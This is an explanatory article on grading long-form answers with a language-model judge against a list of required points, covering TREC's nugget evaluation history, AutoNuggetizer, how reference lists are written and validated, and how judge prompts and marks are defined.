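# Grading responses with a language model against a list of required points: method, validation and known biases

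## What it means to grade by coverage of a list

Grading by coverage scores a written answer against a list, written in advance, of the points a good answer should make. A grader records which of those points each answer contains, and the share it contains is its coverage score. The grader is increasingly a large language model like ChatGPT, which researchers call a judge when it is used this way. The answer being graded is the response, the list of points is the reference list, and the judge's verdict on one point for one response is a mark. Papers call the points nuggets, key points, criteria or rubric items, among other names.

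If someone asks how many calories a Big Mac has, a few lines of code can compare the reply with the right number. But somebody has to read the answers to a question about the causes of a war, because a good answer may run to several hundred words, two good answers may share hardly a sentence, and most answers are partly right. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the slowness of human reading limited grading at the 2024 round of TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference), a series of shared evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Research groups submitted 146 sets of answers. NIST's assessors had the resources to grade 45 of them, and completed that work for 56 of the 301 queries. The automatic version of the evaluation covered all 301.

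### Three ways to ask for a grade

A judge can grade responses in three ways. In pairwise comparison, it compares two responses to the same question and picks the better one. In direct scoring, it gives a single response a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for this, with one whole-number score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity combined. In point-by-point marking, the judge checks one response against the reference list and marks each point as covered or not covered, sometimes with "partly covered" in between.

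Marking point by point is useful mainly because it needs neither a second response nor a numerical scale. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that it therefore avoids a known weakness of both pairwise comparison and direct scoring. A pairwise verdict can flip when the two responses swap places in the prompt. It is also only relative, so the winner may still be poor, and comparing every pair among 45 systems takes 990 comparisons per query. Direct scoring needs no second response, but it does need a calibrated scale, and a prompt like the one above doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7. Two judges with the same opinion of a response can give it different numbers, and a reader who sees the 6 can't tell what the response lacked. A question such as "Does the response state that African rulers exchanged slaves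 for firearms?" is narrower, and anyone who doubts the mark can check it by rereading the response.

Grading answers one at a time against a list may rank them less accurately than comparing them directly. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys who compared answers in pairs recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A GPT-5.4 grader also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared answers in pairs. On US exams, however, a pairwise judge given the rubric did only as well as rubric grading of single answers. Direct comparison may well be the better method for deciding which of two answers is stronger, but a list is more useful when the grader also wants to know what is missing.

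### The method before language models

Grading by coverage of a list predates language-model graders by about two decades. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* reports a NIST pilot with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" and "What is mold?". Two assessors independently graded each response from eight systems. They first scored each response directly, from 0 to 10 for content and from 0 to 10 for organization. Their rankings of the systems agreed on the top two but differed below that, largely because the assessors understood "organization" differently.

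Each assessor then listed facts about the subject, drawing on all the system responses and a definition written by the question's author. Each fact had to be narrow enough for the assessor to decide, yes or no, whether a response contained it. The assessor starred the vital facts, those a good definition must include, and marked where each fact appeared in the responses, counting repeated facts once. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" one list had six points, three of them vital (that Reeve was an actor, the accident, the treatment), and the sample response contained two of those three. After Voorhees combined these marks with a penalty for length, the assessors' rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. The sample was small, at eight systems, but the same people graded the same responses both ways, and their rankings agreed more closely when they used the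 list.

NIST used the method in the question-answering track of TREC 2003, which included definition questions alongside short factual questions and questions that asked for a list (NIST, *Proceedings*, 2003). Marton and Radul (2006), in *Nuggeteer*, count 50 definition questions, 417 points and 54 participating systems, which comes to more than 22,000 separate decisions. According to Voorhees and Dang, in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, assessors judged that a response contained a point if the two matched in concept, regardless of wording.

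*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, by Nenkova and Passonneau, introduced a similar scheme for automatic summarization, called the pyramid method. In the TREC method, one assessor decides which points matter, whereas the pyramid method weights each point by how many people include it. Several people summarize the same documents, annotators identify the pieces of content that recur, and each piece gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that express it. In a set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four included the fact that two Libyans stood officially accused, so that unit has weight 4. The annotators matched all four even though one used "accused" and the others "indicted". Three summaries gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so the date has weight 3. The method is called a pyramid because a few units that everyone mentions sit at the top and many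 that only one person mentions sit at the bottom. It requires extra writing, since Nenkova and Passonneau found that scores for their 100-word summaries needed at least five human summaries behind them to be reliable.

Marking by hand took so many decisions that people soon tried to automate it. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) describes POURPRE, a program that scores responses by counting shared words. For each point, the program finds the fragment of the response that contains the most of the point's words, and gives credit equal to the fraction of the point's words in that fragment. If the best fragment contains three words of a four-word point, the point earns 3/4. Giving rare words extra weight, so that "Huygens" would count for more than "year" in an answer about the Cassini space probe, did no better than the best version of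 the plain count.

This method was crude, but it ranked systems well. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between POURPRE's ranking and the official one, it was 0.88 for TREC 2003 and 0.83 for 2004, but only 0.71 for 2005, by Marton and Radul's figures. These numbers describe whole systems averaged over 50 or more questions, where mistakes on single points can cancel out, and those mistakes could be bad. Marton and Radul's own program, Nuggeteer, classified each point as present or absent. In one experiment they trained it on responses that assessors had already credited, and it then credited a sentence fragment with the point "born brooklyn ny 1900", about the composer Aaron Copland. The fragment discusses Copland's American-sounding music and breaks off one word before "Brooklyn-born". Nuggeteer credited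 it because it shared a string of phrases with an earlier response that did contain the fact.

### The triangle trade example

Pradeep and colleagues took the two steps of the 2003 method, listing and marking, and gave both to a language model, GPT-4o, in a framework they call AutoNuggetizer. They illustrate it with a query from the logs of the Bing search engine: "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". (The triangle trade is the Atlantic trade that carried goods from Europe to Africa, enslaved people from Africa to the Americas, and plantation produce back to Europe.)

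The sample answer, which GPT-4o also wrote, opens with the claim that African rulers had "a significant role in the triangular trade", capturing people and supplying them as slaves to European traders. It then explains that the rulers took people from inland areas to the coast, where European traders bought them. The paper omits the next passage for length. The closing summary repeats the opening claim, adds that the rulers were "driven by the economic benefits they received in exchange", and calls their involvement "crucial for the success and expansion of the transatlantic slave trade".

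The paper compares this answer with five sample points from the model's list, each labeled by importance. An "okay" point is worth having but not essential. GPT-4o assigned the marks.

| Point on the reference list | Importance | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | covered |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | not covered |
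| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly covered |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | covered |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partly covered |

A reader can confirm only some of these marks from the printed sentences. The answer plainly describes capture and sale. Firearms do not appear in the printed text, though "economic benefits they received in exchange" might explain why the judge gave that point partial credit. Nothing printed relates to slavery within Africa, so any basis for the last mark must be in the passage the paper cut.

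The example also shows why shared words are a poor guide to meaning. POURPRE's count, applied by hand to the printed text one sentence at a time and ignoring word endings, gives 0.67 for a point the answer makes and 0.63 for a point it received no credit for. The first point, about the trade's scale, has nine words, and six of them (involvement, was, crucial, for, the, trade) are in the answer's last sentence. The second, about waging wars, has eight, and five of them (African, rulers, to, capture, slaves) are in the first sentence. The answer lacks "waged" and "wars", which are essential to the second point. It also lacks "scale", but "expansion" conveys that idea. To grade both points correctly, a grader has to know which words are essential to the claim and which other words could replace them, and the language model is used to make that judgment.

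### Where the method is in use

Search is still the main field for this kind of grading. At TREC 2025, in the track for systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them, GPT-4.1 marked each point as fully, partly or not supported, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). In medical advice, the benchmark HealthBench has 5,000 test cases and, by Pombal and colleagues' count, 48,562 different criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) supplies more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for long research reports, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses them with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. *SoK* describes how graders of law exams also work from rubrics. The use closest to an audit is a TREC 2025 track called DRAGUN, which Dietz, Li and colleagues entered and discuss in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*. In this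 track, a system investigates a news article and writes a report to help readers decide how far to trust the article. Assessors list what the report should find, for instance that the publisher has faced a lawsuit over copyrighted photographs. The marks can also be used to train models. *Open Rubric System* (2026) is among the papers that convert verdicts on written criteria into a reward, the number that a model learns to increase during reinforcement learning.

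### Coverage and correctness

A coverage score measures how much of the list a response contains, not whether the rest of the response is true or well written. If the sample answer also wrongly stated that the triangle trade began in 1900, all five marks in the table would stay the same.

This limit has been there from the start. Voorhees also wanted to measure the share of a response's content that deserved to be there, but gave up because assessors could not reliably count the facts in a response. For example, it is unclear how many facts there are in a fragment saying that an actor "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of a film. A system that returned the entire document collection would have perfect coverage on every question, so the score also penalizes length. This discourages padding but does nothing about a short falsehood. Pradeep and colleagues omit the length penalty and state that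 their scores measure only the recall of points, leaving citation quality and fluency to other tests.

Coverage scores can miss differences in how well a response's claims are supported. Dietz and colleagues submitted two versions of one report-writing system to another TREC 2025 track, RAGTIME. One version deleted sentences that their cited sources did not back up, and the other skipped that check. Coverage was 0.348 with the check and 0.342 without it, while the share of sentences with proper support was 0.922 with the check and 0.778 without it. Part of the gap in support is expected, because the system filtered its sentences with the same prompt that the track's automatic judge used to grade them.

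Some benchmarks therefore add a second measurement. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, scores each report against a rubric and separately traces every claim in it to an outside source. A longer list can partly replace this second measurement. ResearchRubrics includes criteria on references and on the quality of communication, and HealthBench has negative criteria, which lower a response's score if it meets them. But whoever writes the list has to foresee each error, and *SoK* notes that rubrics in law miss some fundamental errors.

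Grading by a list also gives no credit for good material that nobody listed. In 2005 someone at the University of Maryland answered the open-ended TREC questions by hand and submitted the answers for grading along with those of the automatic systems. The submission scored 0.299 out of 1 on the official measure, which combines coverage with brevity, while the best automatic system scored 0.248. Voorhees and Dang suggest that the low human score may reflect how much people differ over which facts are interesting, and they add that the answers sometimes repeated information the rules excluded. Marton and Radul later regraded the same submission, believing it came from the year's best system. They thought the answers quite good and were often tempted to add new points to the list, and they learned only afterwards that a student had written the answers.

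## Writing the reference list

A judge can only credit points that are on the list, so the writer of the list decides most of what counts as a good response before grading starts. The writer first has to choose how to word each point.

### Topics and claims

Suppose someone asks whether an allergy pill is safe to take before work. The list could contain the topic "side effects" or the claim "may cause drowsiness". If it contains the topic, a judge that applies it literally will credit a response that warns of hair loss, even if the pill doesn't cause hair loss. The judge could reject that response only if it already had the right answer, which the list is supposed to provide. Listing the claim fixes this but allows other errors. The judge may fail to match "don't drive until you know how it affects you" to drowsiness, and a response that correctly warns of a dry mouth gets no credit for that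 unless the list includes it too.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, prefer points that state a claim. Their instructions to a list-writing model give "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad example and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one. If several answers are acceptable, the point lists them all. For example, a point about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics names the three winners, and a response can give any of them, so the judge doesn't have to look anything up.

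Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, identified nine kinds of failure from expert critiques of 85 lists. Two of them match the two mistakes above. An "ungrounded" point, such as "Totals are correct" for a batch of 30 invoices, requires a check but doesn't supply the answer. A "rigid" point requires more than the question does, such as an exact phrase, or one method where others would work.

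A point can also be a question. In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang distinguish questions with a known good answer from open-ended questions, where any reasonable answer counts. The first kind works much like a claim and the second much like a topic. NIST's assessors wrote questions with answers for the evaluation that Dietz and Yang entered. Dietz and Yang used open-ended questions because earlier work had found that questions separate the best systems from the good ones better than facts do.

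Adding short examples to the criteria is a possible compromise. *ResearchRubrics* compared bare criteria with versions that had a few short examples in parentheses. On yes/no marks, the examples raised agreement between judges and human experts by only 0.01 to 0.03 in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each kind of verdict equal weight. But when a language model rewrote the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 0.2, which the paper attributes to shifts in meaning and emphasis.

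### One idea per point

Shen and colleagues' instructions also rule out a point that requires a response both to identify George Washington as the first US president and to mention his two terms. A response that does only one of these can't be correctly marked yes or no. Splitting the point in two solves this. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) likewise told its expert writers to split any criterion that joins conditions with "and".

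The machine-written list in the triangle trade example breaks this rule in its first line, "African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans". A response might describe the sales and say nothing about who did the capturing. A NIST assessor who edited a machine draft for the same query ended up with the simpler "African rulers sold slaves to European traders". (Judges make particular errors on compound points, which come up later under false credit.)

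In *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?*, Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman (2025) wrote each medical fact as a relation between two things, such as "Cause (runx2 mutation, extra teeth)", so a sentence that listed four effects of a mutation became four points. Comparisons and "if, then" statements needed more complicated structures.

Points can be split too finely. The NIST assessor's list for the triangle trade also had separate points for the sale of war captives, of criminals and of debtors. The sample answer earned credit for the sale of slaves but lost the other three points because it didn't say who the slaves had been, which is arguably one omission. The assessor labeled all three "okay", so they don't affect a score that counts only vital points.

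Overlapping points have a similar effect in the other direction. One machine draft for this query listed as separate vital points that the rulers' involvement "was crucial for the transatlantic slave trade" and that their cooperation "enabled large-scale slave trade". A response that makes this one claim will probably get credit for both. Shen and colleagues try to prevent this by asking a model whether the existing points cover 70% or more of a new point's meaning, and dropping the new point if they do.

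Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written lists in various ways and recomputed 17 measures of quality. Merging pairs of points into compound ones made the lists worse for grading but raised the average relevance of a point by 1.5 standard deviations, because a merged point covers more of the task. A program that automatically tunes lists for average relevance will therefore drift toward compound points.

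### How many points, and which ones matter

List lengths vary a lot. Bartles and colleagues' expert lists average 12.45 points, and those in ResearchRubrics average 25.7, with a range of 20 to 43. Among the other benchmarks that ResearchRubrics surveys, the averages run from 14 to 50. If points are equally weighted, a single wrong mark moves the score by 20 percentage points on a list of five and by about three on a list of thirty, but the judge has six times as many marks to give on the longer list.

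*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, uses exactly 30 criteria per case. In a pilot, shorter lists missed core content, longer ones spread the grading over minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. A fixed number also makes counts comparable between cases. To fill out the lists to 30, the physicians gave simple cases a larger share of common criteria, such as communication and safety, and complex cases more patient-specific ones.

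Zheng and colleagues weight these 30 criteria equally and acknowledge that this ignores how much more some clinical errors matter than others. The simplest alternative is to label each point "vital" or "okay", as AutoNuggetizer does. ResearchRubrics uses a finer scale, with weights up to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, meaning that a response that fails to meet them is fundamentally flawed, and criteria with lower weights are optional.

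Finer weights give the person writing the list more chances to make mistakes. Aich and colleagues describe a list for grading a memo on whether to freeze a piece of software for external review. The list gives 5 points each for the filename, the headings and one error figure, but only 1 point for the recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16. To see how common this is, they compared the weights in real expert-written lists with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 lists that could be compared, the less essential criteria got more credit. But the panel was five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so the finding only shows that experts and a model disagreed about importance. I would want human votes before concluding that a fifth of expert lists give more credit to less essential criteria.

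The writer also has to decide whether to list faults. ResearchRubrics includes criteria for likely errors, with weights from -1 for a minor tangent to -5 for something that makes the response harmful. Shen and colleagues avoid negative weights because they say any fault can be turned into a positive criterion. That works for choosing between two responses, which is their purpose, but it changes what a coverage score means. If "recommends aspirin for a small child" becomes "does not recommend aspirin for a small child", a response that says nothing useful earns the point. ClinConsensus has no penalties for unsafe advice, and Zheng and colleagues leave them to future work.

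### How AutoNuggetizer drafts a list

Pradeep and colleagues have GPT-4o write the list from document passages that either NIST's assessors or UMBRELA, an automatic relevance labeler, rated as at least related to the query. GPT-4o receives the query, some of the passages and the current list, which is empty at first. They prompt it to update the list to best cover what the query needs, using at most 30 facts of 1 to 12 words each, with the most important first and no redundancy. GPT-4o returns the whole list and then receives it again with more passages, so a fact that looked important early on can lose its place to a later one.

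A second prompt shows the model up to ten facts at a time and asks it to label each one "vital" or "okay". The program then sorts the facts by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay facts, and occasionally some vital ones when there are more than 20 vital facts.

NIST's assessors also wrote lists by hand for 20 topics, at about 2.5 hours each. For another 36 topics they edited machine drafts, which took about an hour each. These drafts had 30 points and no importance labels. The surplus was deliberate, and the assessors added, deleted and combined points while consulting the relevant documents. The fully automatic procedure ran on the same topics, so the lists can be compared:

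| How the list was made | Topics | Hours of human work per topic | Average number of points | Share labeled vital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | about 2.5 | 13.7 | 59% |
| Automatically, same topics | 20 | none on the list itself | 18.7 | 70% |
| Machine draft, edited by hand | 36 | about 1 | 14.1 | 61% |
| Automatically, same topics | 36 | none on the list itself | 18.2 | 66% |

At these rates, lists for all 301 queries would take about 750 hours by hand or 300 hours with machine drafts. ResearchRubrics took much longer, more than 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours each, though this includes inventing the prompts and having two more people review everything.

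The automatic lists are longer and stricter. Multiplying the averages gives about 8 vital points on a handwritten list and 13 on an automatic list for the same topics. Some of the extra length may come from the procedure, because the program collects up to 30 facts and keeps up to 20, while the people writing by hand had the same limit of 20 but stopped well short of it.

Editing a model's draft is faster than writing a list from scratch, but the editor may just accept the model's choice of important points. ResearchRubrics used no machine drafts for this reason. Pradeep and colleagues suspect this happened to some extent in their own data, because the automatic scores agreed better with scores from edited lists than with scores from handwritten ones.

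### What the writer works from

A model can also write the list from a reference answer or from the question alone. Bartles and colleagues had 17 language models write lists for 40 health questions and scored them against expert lists using F1, which combines the share of the model's points that match an expert point with the share of expert points that the model found. The best F1 score was 76% when models were given the question and a reference answer, 35% when they were given only the question, and 34% when they were given the question and relevant documents.

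This result is weaker evidence against AutoNuggetizer, which also works from documents, than it looks, because the experts took their points from the same reference answer that the 76% model saw. If that answer recommends surgery without saying which kind, a model that correctly names a suitable operation gets no credit for it. Bartles and colleagues point out this problem and argue that it shouldn't change the ranking of the models, since all of them face it, but it does favor the method that had the reference answer. Two lists with different points can still put systems in a similar order, and in a separate test AutoNuggetizer's scores ranked whole systems much as human grading did, though they agreed less well on individual queries.

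Shen and colleagues measured how grading accuracy changes with what the list is written from. Their judge, GPT-4o, picked the better of two responses on JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions. It was right 55.6% of the time with no list, but only 42.9% with a list written from the question alone, which is worse than chance. When the list-writing model could also see eight sample responses, accuracy rose to 66.8%. The drop may come partly from ties, since a generic list can give both responses the same score. The instructions for writing the list also forbid points that answer the question directly, which fits badly with the Ottawa rule and may lead the model to list topics instead.

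*RubricBench* (2026) reports that judges do better when they write their own list first. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, went from 38.8% to 57.8%. The two results come from different benchmarks and prompts, so I don't think they settle whether a quick machine-written list is better than none. In both, the quality of the list makes a large difference. In RubricBench, human-written lists added about another 26 points, and the gap was about as large for the newest models as for small ones.

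### Points that every good response makes

A model that writes from the question alone tends to produce points that any competent response covers. If every system in a comparison covers them, they can't help rank the systems. In ClinConsensus, for example, responses across 11 models met generic criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety 60.2% of the time, but criteria about the clinical content of the case only 38.8% of the time. Every model showed this gap.

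Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, propose deriving the points from differences between better and worse responses. In their method, PrefNugget, a judge compares each response with four others and picks the winners. The method then goes through the pairs, starting with the strongest responses. For each pair, a model looks for questions that the winner answers much better than the loser, reusing earlier questions where possible and adding at most one new one. The process stops at 20 questions or 100 pairs.

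Dietz and colleagues tested this on three TREC 2025 tracks by checking how closely the resulting rankings matched NIST's. PrefNugget did best on one measure in the RAG track and on the DRAGUN track, but combining questions from several methods did best on other measures. Starting from strong responses consistently beat starting from random ones. Questions written from the query alone did surprisingly well on everything except DRAGUN. Five of these questions were often enough, whereas PrefNugget got worse with fewer than 20. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the test queries may be too easy for modern models, whose training already covers most of what the documents would add.

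PrefNugget's best results also came from an unusual score. The judge graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the response's score was its highest grade on any single question, so it did not measure coverage. In the separate evaluation that Dietz and Yang entered, this maximum had a Kendall's tau of 0.39 with the official ranking, compared with 0.36 for a coverage score, the share of questions with a grade of 4 or 5. The difference is small, both values are modest, and a naive length baseline already gave 0.22.

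Shen and colleagues address the same problem by splitting points. If more than two of the eight sample responses satisfy a point, a model replaces it with two narrower ones. A filter then discards any point that favors a response from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over one from a stronger model, GPT-4o. The cycle ends after 15 rejected proposals. The average list grew from 7.4 points to about 20, and with the final weighting GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3%. The filter relies on the stronger model being right, and Shen and colleagues recommend turning it off where people may prefer caution or brevity. They also warn that repeated splitting can produce points about quirks of the sample responses.

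A point's importance is separate from its usefulness for ranking responses. If every response to a question about chest pain says to call an ambulance, that point doesn't help rank them, but a response without it would be dangerous. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two systems is better can drop the point, but one who wants to know whether a response is good enough has to keep it. For most lists, I think it is sensible to keep such points and label them vital, even though they won't affect the ranking.

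### What the list leaves out

Aich and colleagues give the example of a list for the task "Write a 200-word email and include a subject line" that grades only tone, grammar and spelling, and so omits the length and the subject line. A writer can catch such omissions by checking that each requirement in the question has a point on the list. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* requires more broadly that a response meeting every positive criterion and no negative one be a high-quality answer.

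Valid content that the question doesn't explicitly request is harder to catch. Dietz and Yang found signs that PrefNugget questions miss such content when they used the questions to write reports. One version of their system copied whole passages that answered the questions, and another wrote a short sentence with just the answer. The copied passages covered 47.0% of NIST's handwritten points, and the short sentences covered 42.5%. Dietz and Yang attribute the difference to other facts that happened to be in the passages, which the assessors considered essential and the machine's questions had missed. *RubricRAG* (2026) measures such gaps directly by counting the human-written points that a generated list misses. It also counts the list's invented and redundant points.

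A long list can also contain more than anyone would want in an answer. Physicians wrote responses to 285 ClinConsensus cases, and other physicians graded the responses, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Unless most of these physicians gave poor answers, the criteria must include many things that a competent doctor would leave out. A score of 50% on such a list doesn't mean that the response left out half of what the patient needed.

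### Testing the list before using it

Asking a model whether a list is sound doesn't work well yet. Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 their damaged lists along with the 60 originals and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged lists as sound. A simple statistical classifier based on the 17 quality measures identified the type of damage 75% of the time, but it used the change between each damaged list and its original. Someone checking a new list has no original to compare it with.

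In *Omni Demand Understanding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) use a narrower check they call recoverability. In their benchmark, a model watches or listens to a scene and works out what the user wants. Each scene has an annotation, checked by people, that describes the request and the context needed to understand it. The reference list breaks this annotation into points. To test the list, Chen and colleagues gave the judge the annotation itself as if it were a response. The judge should find every point, since they all come from this text. Of 3,956 points, one judge found 99.8% and two others each found 99.6%.

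A point that fails this test probably includes something that isn't in the annotation, or is worded too unclearly for a judge to recognize. Both problems are worth fixing, and the test takes little effort. But passing doesn't rule out false credit, because a judge that marked every point as covered, whatever the text, would score 100%. Grading a text that contains none of the points would test for that. Passing also doesn't show that the list is complete, because deleting half the points at random would leave the result about the same. Chen and colleagues had human reviewers look for missing points separately.

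The annotation is also much easier to grade than a real response, because the points were taken directly from it. When the same three judges graded the stored outputs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, they put its coverage at 64.8%, 63.9% and 60.9%. The judges also differed by 3 to 4 percentage points on the other two systems, but all three ranked the systems in the same order.

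## Asking the model to mark each point

Once the list is ready, the evaluator writes the prompt the judge will receive for each response. It contains the question, the response and the points, then defines the marks the judge can give and the format for returning them.

### What the judge sees

The judge needs to see the question because points are often too short to understand alone. From "May cause drowsiness", for example, it can't tell what causes the drowsiness. The judge doesn't need to know each point's weight, and Pombal and colleagues withheld HealthBench's weights from their judges. Evaluators should also leave out the name of the system that wrote the response.

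Some prompts contain a reference text instead of a list. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models write peer reviews of 240 scientific papers. The judge receives a human review, extracts its key points, and checks whether the model's review mentions them. Nobody has to write a list, but the judge extracts the points again for every review it grades, so two models that review the same paper may be graded against different lists.

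### Defining the marks

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, also compared model-written reviews with human ones, for 98 health research papers. They extracted the human reviewers' points first and then had a judge, Qwen3-32B, look for each one. Their prompt, Gao and colleagues' prompt and the AutoNuggetizer prompt all use three marks, with different definitions:

| Prompt | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
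|---|---|---|---|
| Pradeep and colleagues (AutoNuggetizer) | fully captured | partially captured | not captured at all |
| Gao and colleagues | clear, specific and elaborated | vague or brief, with too little elaboration | not addressed |
| Preiss and Yang | clearly makes the same point in enough detail | same broad idea, but generic, weaker or missing an important detail | not mentioned |

Suppose a response mentions in passing that some African rulers traded slaves for guns. This fully captures the point about firearms, but under Gao and colleagues' definitions it might get only partial credit because it is brief. Penalizing brevity makes sense in peer review, where a criticism without details is of little use to an author, but it would encourage padding in responses graded against a list of facts.

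"Partially captured" has a different problem, because the judge has to decide what counts as a part. In the triangle trade example, GPT-4o gave partial credit for the point about firearms but none for the one about waging wars, although the printed text describes rulers capturing people. The omitted passage may explain the difference, or GPT-4o may have treated a missing detail more leniently than a missing main claim, which is sensible but isn't in its instructions. When NIST's assessors marked the same responses against the same lists, they gave partial credit for 3.5% to 6.6% of points, while GPT-4o gave it for about 18%. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that their prompt may be the reason.

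The definitions also have to cover contradictions. Preiss and Yang tell their judge to count a point as covered or partly covered even if the model's review evaluates it the opposite way, and to record the disagreement in a separate field. If a human reviewer calls the sample too small and the model praises its size, the model still gets credit for discussing the sample. This rule suits a study of which issues reviewers raise, but if the required points were facts, a response claiming that African rulers refused to sell slaves would get credit for the point that they sold them.

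HealthBench's prompt, which Pombal and colleagues reprint, allows only two marks, met and not met, so it needs rules for borderline cases. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the response meets all of them, but examples after "such as" are optional. If a criterion lists nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples of how iron pills upset the stomach, a response that mentions only cramps still meets it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses almost the same wording.

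The HealthBench prompt also has two worked examples for criteria that describe faults. The correct mark for a concise response on the criterion "Is overly verbose" is "not met", even though being concise is a strength. Without the examples, a judge might use "met" to mean that the response is good.

*Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, has a useful rule for paraphrase: the judge should be "strict about factual accuracy but flexible about wording". It also lets the judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess. This mark should be rare on a coverage list, because if the judge has read the whole response and can't find a point, the response doesn't cover it.

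### Evidence and output format

AutoNuggetizer's judge is told to return only a list of labels, in the same order as the points, without explaining them. This keeps the output short, but a reader can't see what a mark is based on. If the judge skips a point, every later label is matched to the wrong point. Numbering the points prevents this. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, forces every reply into a fixed data structure so that a program can read it, and retries a failed call up to three times.

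HealthBench prompts the model for an explanation and then a verdict. The order matters because a language model writes its output from beginning to end, so an explanation written after the verdict can justify it but can't affect it. Preiss and Yang ask for a short quotation from the review as evidence, which is easier to check than an explanation, but their format puts it after the mark.

A program can also search the response for each quotation and flag any that the judge made up. A real quotation may still fail to support the mark, but a person can read five quotations much faster than a long response and will often see the problem right away.

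### A prompt for the triangle trade

The following prompt, which is untested, puts these choices together. The response and the five points from the machine-written list would go below it.

> Below are a response to the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade" and five numbered points. For each point, first copy the words in the response that come closest to making it, or write "none". Then mark the point "covered" if the response makes the whole claim, in any wording; "partly covered" if it makes the same claim, but more vaguely or without a detail; and "not covered" otherwise, including when it only raises the topic or says the opposite. Go by what the response says, even if you know more about the subject. Return one line per point with its number, the quotation and the mark.

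Applying these definitions by hand to the printed parts of the sample answer gives the two difficult points different marks. The closest words to the point about wars are "capturing individuals from inland areas". They contain no claim that anyone fought a war, so that point is "not covered". The closest words to the point about firearms are "the economic benefits they received in exchange", a vaguer version of the same claim, so that point is "partly covered". Both marks match GPT-4o's, but the definitions now give a reason for the difference.

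### One point, a batch or the whole list

The judge can mark one point per call, a batch of points or the whole list. AutoNuggetizer uses batches of up to ten. Its lists have at most 20 points, so a response never needs more than two calls. For 45 systems that each answer 301 queries, the numbers of calls would be:

| Points per call | Calls per response | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18.7 on average | about 253,000 |
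| Up to ten | at most 2 | at most 27,090 |
| The whole list | 1 | 13,545 |

Marking one criterion per call raises the cost much less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected 5,003 marks on roughly 1,060 texts from each of three low-priced judges, first with one criterion per call and then with the whole rubric. Marking one at a time took nearly five times as many calls, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it cost about 1.2 times as much, though a change in which providers handled the requests may have affected that figure. Presumably much of the cost is for the reasoning and verdicts, which the judge has to write either way.

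These texts were mostly short and had about five criteria each. A judge that marks 25 criteria one at a time on a long research report must process the report 25 times, so the cost difference could be larger for such reports.

The usual reason for marking one point per call is to avoid the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion affects the marks on others. Human raters show this effect, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite work that finds related effects in language models. In their own experiment, however, the main findings were the same whether the model marked one point per call or the whole list at once. In longer lists, a point's place in the prompt can also affect its mark. To save money, an evaluator could mark a few dozen responses both ways and use the whole list if the marks hardly change.

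### Asking for one overall number

A judge could also read the whole list and return only the total. Pombal and colleagues tested a prompt in which the judge returns the number of criteria met as a fraction, such as "2/3". This takes one call, the same as marking all the points together, and the output is shorter.

But the total, like a direct score, doesn't show what the response lacked. If a judge returned "2/5" for the triangle trade answer, the evaluator also couldn't tell whether the judge had counted the partly covered points, and couldn't work out a score on the vital points alone. The judge also has to count correctly, which a program would do without error.

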